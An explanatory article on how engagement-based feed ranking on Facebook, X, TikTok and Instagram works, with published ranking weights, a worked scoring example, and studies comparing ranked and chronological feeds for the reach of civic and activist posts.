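# Engagement-optimised feeds and the reach of civic and activist content

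## How does a feed decide what people see, and why might civic posts lose out?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Software known as a recommender system selects and orders the posts separately for each user. Companies rank posts because users follow more accounts than they can keep up with, so many posts go unseen whatever the order. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites Instagram's own figure that by 2016, before the company began to rank posts, users were missing 70% of what was in their feeds.

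For more than a decade, activists and researchers have worried that feeds leave out civic content more often than other posts. Civic content means posts about elections, laws, public policy or social issues, including news, politicians' posts and advocacy. Activist content is civic content that urges people to support a cause or take part in collective action, such as a petition or a march.

### From the author to the screen

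Suppose a tenants' association posts on its Facebook Page that the city council will vote on rent rules on Thursday, and asks people to come. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes what happens when a follower opens the app. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out any flagged for breaking the site's rules. A lightweight model then narrows these to about 500 posts, using signals such as who wrote the post, how the user has responded to that author before, whether the post is a photo, a video or a link, and how many friends have liked it. If the follower has ignored the association for months, the notice may be dropped at this stage.

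Further models estimate whether the user would scroll past, click, comment on or share each remaining post. Meta says elsewhere that it uses more than 100 prediction models. Some of them estimate opinions, such as whether the user would call the post "worth your time" in a survey. The system combines the estimates into a relevance score, sorts the posts by it, spaces out posts of the same type, and mixes in recommended posts and advertisements. The council notice might rank sixth, or it might rank three-hundredth, where it is still in the feed but hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see it.

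The feed sorts posts to maximise a quantity called the ranking objective. Platforms build it mostly from engagement signals, which are recorded user actions such as likes, comments, shares, clicks and time spent. Companies have broader aims, including earning advertising revenue and keeping users coming back. Narayanan explains that they use engagement as a proxy for these aims because no one can measure how showing one post to one person affects revenue next year, whereas platforms can immediately record whether that person reacted.

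X ranks posts in much the same way. According to the description X published with its code in May 2026, the "For You" feed first drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A model then predicts fifteen possible actions for each remaining post. The post's score is a weighted sum of those predictions, with predicted blocks, mutes and reports counting against it. After posts are selected, another filter removes spam, violence and gore. X states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and its list of filters contains no rule about politics. But the release also includes software that sorts posts into categories, and Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code is enough to establish what X amplifies or restricts.

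A company can apply its policies at any of these points. It can remove a post before ranking starts, or keep the post and lower its score. Demotion means using a deliberate rule to lower the ranking of a whole class of posts without removing them. "Shadowban" is the popular word for a demotion or restriction that the platform does not disclose to the affected account.

### Followers and strangers

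The tenants' association has a harder time reaching people who do not already follow it. Facebook uses a separate system for out-of-network recommendations, which show users posts from accounts they do not follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* draws on public posts across the site, but only those that meet an additional set of recommendation guidelines. A post can therefore be allowed on Facebook and appear to followers as usual, yet be ineligible for recommendation to anyone else. The Conversation reported that Instagram and Threads did this with politics in 2024, when they stopped recommending political posts by default but left them in followers' feeds. Meta later reversed course. The recommendation system can be of some use for collective action, because it predicts whether a user will click an event's RSVP button, using signals that include the distance to the venue.

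Recommendations now make up a large part of what people see. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 49.6% of US views in Facebook's main feed between April and June 2026 came from friends, groups and followed accounts, and 36.6% came from recommendations. SpaceDaily reported that a US federal judge, ruling for Meta in an antitrust case in November 2025, found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. These shares of time can be much lower than 49.6% because that figure also counts groups and Pages, and because a video takes longer to watch than a status update takes to read. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*, quotes the judge as saying that users who once checked updates from friends now "scroll through AI-recommended content".

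Narayanan distinguishes platforms where posts go to subscribers, platforms where subscribers pass posts on to their own followers, and platforms where software matches each post to whoever seems likely to respond. Real platforms combine these, and the mix affects how much a following helps organisers. Five thousand committed members can spread a call to action widely where resharing dominates, but the number of followers matters little where matching dominates, because the reach of each new post depends on the predicted response to it.

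### What counts as civic, and what counts as reach

The definition of civic content is hard to apply. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* describes political posts as those "potentially related to things like laws, elections or social topics", and "social topics" could include a school lunch menu. Meta reported that in the spring of 2026, two of the outside websites with the most viewers on Facebook in the US were the fundraising site GoFundMe, with 97.8 million, and the petition site Change.org, with 26.4 million. A petition to save a library is activist content by any definition, but an appeal for help with one family's hospital bill is a private matter unless the family adds a sentence about insurance companies.

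Studies define political content differently. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a 2023 study of Twitter, relied on participants to judge whether each tweet was "about a political or social issue". *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) used an automated classifier on three contested topics. Two studies can get different results for how political a feed is because they counted different posts as political.

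Reach is the number of people who see a post, which can be smaller than its number of views. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Outside researchers often have neither figure and use likes, comments and shares instead. These can mislead, because an argument among two hundred people can make a post look widely seen. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) cautioned that the posts most people see are not necessarily the ones that draw the most engagement.

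Political and activist Pages can reach large audiences. In the same spring quarter, the Page of conservative commentator David J. Harris Jr. was the most widely viewed on US Facebook, with 139.4 million viewers, and The Other 98%, a progressive activist Page, had 92.2 million. But the top twenty Pages made up only about 1.6% of views, so their success is weak evidence of how many people the tenants' association can reach.

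### Ferguson and the Ice Bucket Challenge

The best-known example of this worry comes from Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, on August 9, 2014, and protests followed. In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recalls the evening of August 13, when police with armoured vehicles and snipers faced the crowds. She followed about a thousand people on Twitter, which still used a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first), and posts about Ferguson came to dominate it. On Facebook it was "as if nothing had happened", and her feed was full of the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves pouring cold water over their heads for a medical charity.

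Tufekci then switched Facebook to chronological order and found that some of her friends had been posting about Ferguson all along. She attributed the posts' absence from her usual feed to the way the software ranked them, rather than to a plot. Few people will click "Like" on a story about a teenager's death, she reasoned, so the software had little evidence of her friends' interest, and a post that starts low gets fewer chances to collect the reactions that would raise it.

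Contemporary figures seemed to support her. Digiday's *Why Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson* used data from SimpleReach, an analytics firm that worked with about a thousand publishers. Facebook sent an average of 256 visits to each Ferguson story and 2,106 to each Ice Bucket story. But these averages depend on the number of stories, and Zuckerman, discussing the same data, estimates that there were roughly eight times as many Ferguson stories as Ice Bucket stories, for about the same total exposure. On that reading, Facebook users gave the two subjects similar attention, at least through publishers' links, but many newsrooms split the Ferguson traffic. Publishers' data would also miss most of the home videos that made the challenge famous. Twitter users discussed both subjects too, with Digiday reporting 3.6 million tweets about the protests and 2.3 million about ice buckets.

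The contrast between Facebook and Twitter is weak evidence about ranking, because their users differed as well as their software. Pew Research Center's *Where was Ferguson in my Facebook feed?* noted that most people went to Facebook for friends and family. Only 34% of those who got news there followed any journalist or news organisation. Of those followers, 31% often saw headlines in their feed, compared with 10% of those who followed none. A Twitter account that follows a thousand people around the world, many of them interested in protest, would show different posts from a Facebook account used for friends and family, even if both platforms ranked posts the same way.

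Tufekci's switch to chronological order is better evidence, since it changed only the order and kept the friends and the evening the same. It shows that ranking had hidden some posts from her. But it comes from one user, and Facebook kept returning her to the ranked feed before she could look properly. It also leaves open whether the posts sank because of their subject or their form. BuzzFeed News' *How Ferguson Exposed Facebook's Breaking News Problem* has a relevant anecdote about a woman who was frustrated by the silence and published her thoughts on the protests as a fake marriage announcement. The post was still about the protests, but it stayed near the top of a friend's feed for some time because Facebook gave marriages a great deal of weight.

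### Three reasons for low reach

Low reach may be an unintended side effect of the ranking objective. The system favours posts that prompt certain actions, and posts about rent hearings seldom prompt them, even from people who would want to know about the hearings. Alternatively, staff may have deliberately limited the reach of a class of posts. Or the audience may just not be interested, in which case the association's posts would do badly under any ranking.

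These explanations call for different remedies. A company can change its signals or repeal a rule, but neither will do much for a post that people don't want. The explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, and the side effect and the indifferent audience overlap because the predictions come from what audiences did before. Tufekci's friends who cared about Ferguson but clicked nothing would leave almost the same record as friends who were bored by it. Telling them apart requires other information, such as users' stated preference (what they say they want to see when asked) or what they do when shown the post.

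Demotion is no easier to spot. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. Luck produces swings of that size too. On TikTok, Narayanan notes, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. An organiser whose post flops therefore can't tell from that post alone whether the platform demoted it.

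*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* found no evidence that the platform moderately or heavily suppressed one side of the three topics. Posts on the oppositional side drew more reactions per view, so the paper suggests that the audience's intensity partly explains the perception of suppression. These results count against shadowbans that penalise a particular stance, but such a test would not detect a demotion that affected both sides equally.

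### Reduced compared with what?

A claim that a feed reduces civic content needs a baseline, which is usually the chronological feed. The model study is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), for which Twitter had randomly assigned a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts to a feed without personalised ranking. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups come from the feed and not from the people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares the ranked and chronological feeds of the same real users at the same moment. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) sends automated accounts through both feeds on X and reports the percentage by which a type of post appears more often in the ranked one, so 0% means no difference.

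The chronological feed does not show what people would see if ranking had never existed, however. When automated accounts browse both feeds, their reactions in one may change what X shows them in the other. A more serious problem is that ranking influences whom people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which users of the ranked feed began following conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching to chronological order. Posts in a feed of followed accounts also miss most of the strangers whom recommendations might have reached, and such a feed favours whoever posts most often. If ranked feeds turn out to carry less politics, comparing the feeds cannot by itself show whether a demotion rule or the ranking objective was responsible,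 since both operate in the ranked feed.

Comparing feeds before and after a policy change works well when the start date is known. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) takes this approach. Its weakness is that elections, wars and changes in publishers' habits over the same months can also affect what people see. The conclusion also depends on whether a study measures the amount of political content or its share of the feed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined a January 2018 change that lowered the priority of posts from Pages, and found that politics became a larger share of feeds while the volume of political content barely moved.

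The remaining option is to compare civic posts with similar non-political ones, such as the association's rent notice with its summer picnic announcement. This keeps the author and followers the same, but the picnic may be more appealing. A researcher could correct for that by choosing posts with equal numbers of likes and comments. But if the system shows rent notices to fewer people because they draw fewer likes, matching on likes removes the effect the study was meant to find.

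## Why would a system that maximises attention favour entertainment?

Meta and X both rank posts by a score, and the arithmetic behind the score is simple:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

Each prediction estimates one thing that this viewer might do with this post. It can be a probability, such as a 2% chance of a like, or an amount, such as eight seconds of viewing. The company chooses the weights, which set how much each action counts. Audience taste affects the score through the predictions, which a model learns from people's past behaviour, while the ranking objective affects it through the weights. The company can also demote one class of posts by making an exception to the weights.

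The sum used to rank posts has no term for comedy or council hearings, so whether it favours one over the other depends on which user actions the company counts and how heavily it weights them. Companies have mostly not published those weights.

### The weights that are public

The best-known set of weights comes from internal Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked and The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. In 2018 Facebook had adopted an objective called Meaningful Social Interactions. A like earned a post one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment or an event RSVP earned thirty. Interactions between people who were not friends earned less; *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) puts the multiplier at 0.3 to 0.5. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, said at the time that news people shared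 and talked about would get a "tailwind", and that news they only read would get less distribution.

TikTok's formula leaked the same year in an internal document described by The New York Times. The formula multiplied each prediction (likes, comments, plays and playing time) by a value, then added the results. The document called this version highly simplified, and the values were not made public.

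Twitter published part of its code in March 2023. Messing calls the release "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, but it did include weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 27 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then answered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis found a heavy negative weight on feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", and apparently no prediction of viewing time. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time the analysis appeared.

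X released the code of its rebuilt system in January 2026 without the weights, as PPC Land reported. It added them on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author and 20 for copying the post's link. The negative weights are much larger, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the same code, also lists a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing.

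Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. Some readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a large weight. A reply had 54 times the weight of a like on Twitter in 2023 and ten times the weight on X in August 2026, but ratios between weights are not enough to determine which posts will rank highest.

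These numbers are already out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the latest code, a user called Mick reported that a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72 by December 2026. Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that Elon Musk, X's owner, announced changes in October meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

### A council hearing against a comic clip

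Which post ranks higher can depend on the weights given to likes, comments and viewing time. In an invented example, two posts are candidates for the next place in somebody's feed. One is a tenants' association's call to attend Thursday's council hearing, for which the model predicts a 0.02 probability of a like, a 0.015 probability of a comment and 8 seconds of viewing. The other is a comic clip, for which it predicts a 0.05 probability of a like, a 0.002 probability of a comment and 25 seconds of viewing.

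| Scoring rule | Council post | Comic clip |
|---|---|---|
| like × 1 + comment × 15 | 0.245 | 0.08 |
| like × 1 + seconds × 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| like × 1 + comment × 15, but comment × 0 for political posts | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| like × 0.5 + comment × 5 + seconds × 0.004 (X, August 2026) | 0.117 | 0.135 |

The first row is evidence against the claim that engagement ranking as such favours entertainment. The council post wins there by three to one because its few comments carry a lot of weight. In the second row, the company rewards time instead, and the clip wins by the same margin. If the company rewards both, with a weight of 15 on comments and 0.01 on seconds, the council post scores 0.325 and the clip 0.33. Small changes to either weight would then decide which of them people see.

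The third row shows a demotion. Someone at the company has decided not to count comments on political posts, so the council post loses more than nine-tenths of its score. To an outsider, the result looks much like the second row, because the clip is well ahead in both.

The last row applies X's published weights to the same predictions. It is only a rough guide, because the real formula has about sixty terms and X may rescale viewing time before adding it in, but it suggests that X's mix of signals is near the point where either post could rank higher.

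The predictions are the weak part of the example. They rest on the assumptions that civic posts draw few likes and many comments, and that clips hold people for longer. That is plausible for a post calling people to a hearing, but a civic post can also be a gripping two-minute video. The predictions are also for a single viewer. An association member who comments on all its posts might have a comment probability of 0.2, which would put the notice far ahead of the clip under the first and last rows. The scores in the other two rows would stay the same, because comments earn no points there.

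### Posts that send people away

Campaigns usually want people to do something outside the app, such as sign a petition, give money or register to speak at a hearing. When the appeal works, the user leaves, and the company can't show the advertisements that would have come next. A platform that tries to maximise session length (how long a user stays in one visit) therefore has a reason to show such posts less.

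There is less evidence that platforms act on this reason than activists tend to assume. X's August weights give a click on an outside link a small reward of 0.2, less than half the weight of a like. When a neighbour copies the notice's link to paste into the building's group chat, that action gets a weight a hundred times larger. Facebook's 2018 weights gave a high value to one call to action, the event RSVP, which people can answer without leaving the site. So these formulas favour actions that continue the conversation over actions that complete the task, which is different from penalising links.

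The evidence for an outright penalty on posts with links comes from Buffer, a social media scheduling company. According to PostEverywhere, another scheduling company, Buffer found that link posts from X accounts without a Premium subscription have had median engagement of zero since March 2025. This figure measures reactions rather than reach, so a penalty is one of several possible explanations. People who follow a link often don't come back to press "like", so link posts would collect fewer reactions even if X showed them as widely as other posts. Accounts that post only automated links would also lower the median.

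More direct signs have since appeared in X's code. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click, and that a labelled post is supposed to lose the points for the action it solicits. Organisers often write such posts, for example "Please share this before Thursday". The public code is missing a switch that would confirm the rule is live, though Mick guesses that it is on. X has also built a rule, currently switched off, that would apply a 70% cut to posts from strangers that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes or an unusual number of link clicks. That rule would probably affect calls to action, because people share them without necessarily liking them.

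### The first few viewers

A system that learns from reactions has to show a new post to someone before it has much data on the post. X's August code contains such a trial for small accounts. If the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views, the software can lift the post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a viewer's feed. By December, Mick writes, X had opened the trial to accounts with up to 50,000 followers and limited it to viewers who read the post's language.

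This helps a tenants' association in a way that a plain ranking would not, but a system can learn only so much from a short trial. If the invented council post, with its 1.5% chance of a comment from each viewer, is shown to fifty people, the chance that none of them comments is 0.985^50, or about 47%. All fifty, however, produce a viewing time. The system can therefore learn that a clip holds people's attention much faster than it can learn that a notice gets them talking. Luck evens out over many posts, but the association has only one hearing to announce, and only until Thursday to announce it.

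Tufekci's account of Ferguson depends on this kind of early failure, but X's current system weakens the argument somewhat. Its main formula predicts each viewer's response from that viewer's history, not from how many likes the post already has. A post can therefore still spread after a slow first hour if the model can identify its likely supporters. The code shows that trials exist, but not how many civic posts fail them.

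### Followers count for less

An organisation's followers used to be a dependable audience. On X, having followers now does little more than make a post a candidate for their feeds. xAI, which publishes X's code, describes a single model that ranks posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from everybody else. Meta's figures suggest a similar shift on Facebook, where more than a third of US feed views come from recommendations.

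This matters more to the association than to the comedian. A joke can amuse strangers in any city, but a hearing about one city's rents concerns the people who live there, and the model correctly predicts that most strangers will scroll past it. The association spent years recruiting its members, but its notice now competes for their attention with the funniest clips the software can find anywhere. National causes do better because the software can find them thousands of sympathetic strangers.

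X still gives some preference to followed accounts by multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs an initial score a third higher to rank equally. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Campaigns have long relied on supporters passing a message to their own followers, and X now puts those reposts at a disadvantage to original posts from followed accounts.

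In July 2026 X also began to favour posts from mutual followers, meaning people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this correction should not have been necessary. The change raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between mutuals. In the invented example, the council post would then score 0.342, far ahead of the clip's 0.165. However, the association would benefit only if it followed its members back, and many organisations follow hardly anyone.

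X also filters posts more strictly when the viewer doesn't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 visibility checks that apply only to such posts. Some are spam detectors set to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. The August code also has a filter, which X's May description did not list, that removes certain posts from recommendations for Brazil's 2026 elections to comply with the country's electoral law. It treats posts from followed accounts differently, so an organiser there could keep their existing audience but reach no one new.

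The shift towards recommendation is well documented, but the claim that it reduces the reach of civic posts is mostly inferred from how the systems work. That inference is strongest for small, local organisations.

### Benefits that leave no trace

Suppose forty tenants read the notice, scroll on without interacting with it, and turn up on Thursday. The council caps the rent increase, and several thousand people who never saw the post pay less rent than they otherwise would. The platform's log contains only forty short viewing times. Most of a comic clip's benefit goes to the viewer while they watch, in a form the log can record.

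This is logically the most secure of the arguments, because a formula can reward only what it contains, and none of the public lists of predicted actions includes attending a meeting. Meta's "worth your time" survey partly makes up for this, and X also sometimes places a survey in the feed. But viewers can report only what a post was worth to them, not how it benefited their neighbours.

Two studies suggest that ranking by engagement misses things people care about. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feed to express, and a language model scored posts by those values. The resulting order was uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed, which leaned towards individualistic values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between content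 that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed should put first. Neither study shows that the missing things are civic, since someone who asks for more tradition or kindness might be shown family photographs.

### Anger produces comments

Many users complain that their feeds contain too much politics, even though we would expect a system that favours entertainment to show very little. The reason may be the weight the ranking formula gives to comments. People comment on what annoys them, politics reliably annoys people, and a formula that rewards replies doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. A landlord who jeers under the association's post raises its score in the same way as a tenant who promises to attend.

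Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a test of this on X by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They surveyed 715 users about their personal values, using a standard scale of nineteen values that includes humility and hedonism, and scored how well the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds matched those values. Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and X was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values. 404 Media (2026) adds that self-described Democrats got more of this "ragebait", for reasons that remain unclear.

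The first finding is more informative. People choose the accounts in their "Following" feed, so posts by strangers would probably fit their values less well even if X ignored replies. But the engagement result explains why software that predicts responses would pick disagreeable posts. These posts aren't always political, and many arguments on X are about football or parenting.

Where the mechanism does lift civic content, it favours posts that provoke argument. "The council votes on rent rules on Thursday at seven" gives readers nothing to argue about. An activist post about the same hearing that says "The councillor who owns nine flats is about to vote on your rent" could draw several times as many replies from supporters and opponents combined. Under a formula that rewards comments heavily, the association has good reason to write the second post, and the plain notice may still rank below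 the clip.

Anger can also lower a post's score. At X's August weights, the invented council post scored 0.117. A predicted 0.27% chance (about 1 in 370) that the viewer will press "not interested" would cancel that, since 0.0027 × 43.2 is about 0.117. A post that pleases half its audience and irritates the other half could therefore do well among people who enjoy a quarrel and disappear from the feeds of those who don't. The large negative weights, the label for posts that bait replies, and Musk's October announcement all suggest that X has been trying to limit the reach posts gain from argument, though none of them shows how far it has succeeded.

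### A model of the feedback loop

A formula that rewards active responses also changes what later users see, because the software ranks content for them partly by what earlier users did. Germano and colleagues' mathematical model of this loop is the clearest account of how attention could amplify political content.

In the model, users arrive one after another wanting to know about some uncertain fact, such as how good a candidate is. Each already holds an opinion, drawn from a bell curve centred on the truth. The platform offers a list of news items, whose positions also follow a bell curve around the truth. Before clicking, a user can see only which side an item is on. Three assumptions about behaviour do most of the work:

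- Users mostly click on items from their own side.
- They click more readily on items near the top of the list.
- After clicking, they may "highlight" the item, meaning like or share it, but only if it lies close to their own opinion, and people with extreme opinions highlight more often than moderates.

The platform then updates the item's popularity. A click adds 1, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight on highlights. The next user sees the items ranked by popularity.

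If η, the weight on highlights, is zero, only clicks count, and what people read clusters around the truth. As η rises, an item's share of popularity becomes roughly proportional to 1 + η × μ, where μ is its number of highlights per click. Suppose a moderate item gets one highlight for every ten clicks and an extreme one gets three. When η is zero, the two are equal. When η is 10, their factors are 2 and 4, so the extreme item gains popularity twice as fast, moves up the list, and gets clicks from moderates who would not have looked for it. Total engagement rises, but what people read moves further from the truth, and the gap between what the left and the right read widens. Tailoring the list to each side widens that gap further.

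D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), who include two of the model's three inventors, tested the loop with people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They first had recruits choose from lists of up to ten news articles, and confirmed the three assumptions. They then simulated groups of 250 artificial users, with a thousand runs for each setting. Finally, they let participants' clicks and highlights reorder the list for whoever came next. A ranking with strong personalisation and a large reward for highlights led to more extreme and more polarised reading than a neutral one. The human experiment switched both features on together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It also took place on a bare website, without everyday conditions such as being tired or waiting for a bus.

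Evidence from outside the laboratory is less settled. Germano and colleagues found that Americans and Italians who relied on the internet for political information, especially Facebook users, became more extreme relative to others after Facebook's 2018 change. They acknowledge that large randomised experiments in 2020 changed what people saw on Facebook without measurably changing their attitudes, but suggest that the experiments, which lasted three months, may have been too short.

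The model has a larger gap when it comes to comparing the hearing with the clip, because every item in it is news. It can show why an angry article beats a measured one, but it includes no entertainment and no users who leave political news to watch it. Adding these would make the outcome depend on μ again. If viewers laugh at the clip and move on without liking or sharing it, a higher η helps political content. If they like and share it freely, the clip rises along with extremist content, and the measured article loses to both.

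That gap matters for the paper's proposed remedy, a tax on each highlight, which would give platforms a reason to choose a lower η. The paper raises the possibility of taxing politics and entertainment at different rates. A tax on political highlights alone should make the extreme article less prominent, but on a platform that also rewards viewing time, it could push the hearing notice down too, leaving the clip at the top of the feed.

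## Do ranked feeds show less political content than chronological ones?

Whether ranked feeds show less political content depends on the platform. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the ranked feed contained somewhat less political content than the chronological one. On X, researchers found more political content in the ranked feed in both 2023 and 2024, although in the 2023 study ranking cut news organisations' share of the feed by more than half.

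### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The evidence for Meta's platforms comes from an experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). It ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, spanning the US presidential election. The researchers recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and a group of Instagram users. They gave a random selection of them a chronological feed, and the rest kept the ranked one. Meta's researchers helped run the study. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the company could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

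Ranked feeds showed participants less political content than chronological ones on both Facebook and Instagram. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds on average, and the chronological feed raised that share by 15.2%, or about two extra posts in every hundred. On Instagram, where 5.3% of posts were political, the chronological feed raised the share by 4.8%, or one extra post in about four hundred.

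Posts from untrustworthy sources rose much more steeply, by 68.8% on Facebook and 22.1% on Instagram, from average shares of 2.6% and 1.3%. That is 1.8 extra posts per hundred on Facebook and 0.3 on Instagram, close to the whole rise in political posts on each platform. The two categories don't necessarily overlap, since an untrustworthy source can post about non-political topics such as diets. But if they mostly did, then ranking in 2020 largely held back unreliable political material, and a trustworthy source such as a tenants' association may have lost very little reach.

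Facebook's ranked feed showed people less political content than the chronological feed, but more uncivil content. Uncivil posts, about 3.2% of Facebook feeds, became 43% rarer when participants switched to chronological order. There was no such fall on Instagram.

These percentages are shares of the feed, and people with the chronological feed spent less time on Meta's sites. They spent 37% more time per day than the average US user, while participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more, so switching to the chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth. A user who scrolls for eight minutes instead of ten, at the same speed, sees about 8% fewer political posts even if politics has a 15% larger share of the feed.

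Messing, a researcher who had worked at both Facebook and Twitter, examined the experiment's supplementary results in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). He notes that ranking reduced both political posts from like-minded sources and political news from partisan ones. Like-minded political posts should have increased if ranking simply favoured politics that users agreed with. Messing concludes that "political content is not doing well in Newsfeed ranking".

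A companion experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from a random group's Facebook feeds for three months. Political content's share of those feeds fell by nearly 20%, and political news fell by more than half. Participants also ended up knowing less about the news. Untrustworthy content fell by 30.6%, but, according to a report in *Science* quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, people saw more uncivil content.

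Resharing is separate from ranking, and chronological feeds can include reshares too, but the result shows how much political content depends on people resharing it. If a platform shows fewer reshares, as X now does by discounting reposts, civic posts are likely to lose more reach than holiday photos, even if the company isn't trying to reduce political content.

### The emergency measures

Meta changed the ranked feed during the chronological-feed experiment, introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to make unreliable news less visible after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, which altered the feed used as the comparison. Using separate Facebook data on more than a thousand news sources, they estimated that unreliable outlets'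 share of news views fell by around 24%. The period they examined ran from election day to March 8, 2021, so it overlapped with the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment.

This weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but probably does not reverse it. In the experiment, the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Undoing a 24% fall for the whole thirteen weeks would still leave it about 22% lower. This correction is rough, partly because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It is too large for the weeks before the election, when the measures were not in force, but a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of their effect, which would make the correction too small.

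The effect on political content as a whole is harder to estimate. The measures targeted unreliable news, not politics, but Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the measures could explain some of the other results if the same people consume both misinformation and partisan news. This suggestion is worth taking seriously because political and untrustworthy posts rose by nearly the same number of percentage points.

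Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results. This was a fair general caution, but it did not tell readers that the system had changed halfway through the experiment. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on an editorial in *Science*, which had published the experiment. The editorial conceded that the emergency measures may have influenced the experiment's conclusions. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique addressed to two of the project's researchers, adds that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

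The dispute also bears on why posts lose reach. If temporary rules could cut unreliable outlets' share of news views by around a quarter, some of the gap between Facebook's two feeds came from company policy rather than from predictions about what people would click.

### X in the summer of 2023

X let all its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need the company's cooperation for their study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Through the polling company YouGov, they paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

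Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. It ran for 784 people at the start and 599 at the end. A language model then labelled every post by political leaning and the type of account it came from.

| Share of the first 100 posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts, from any account | 46.5% | 50.2% |
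| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other accounts | 4.5% | 4.7% |

On X, ranking increased activists' share of the feed by more than a quarter and entertainment's share, which was larger to begin with, by about a fifth. Both gained at the expense of news outlets, whose share fell by 58%. Ranking can therefore promote political content from activists while reducing the visibility of political content from news outlets.

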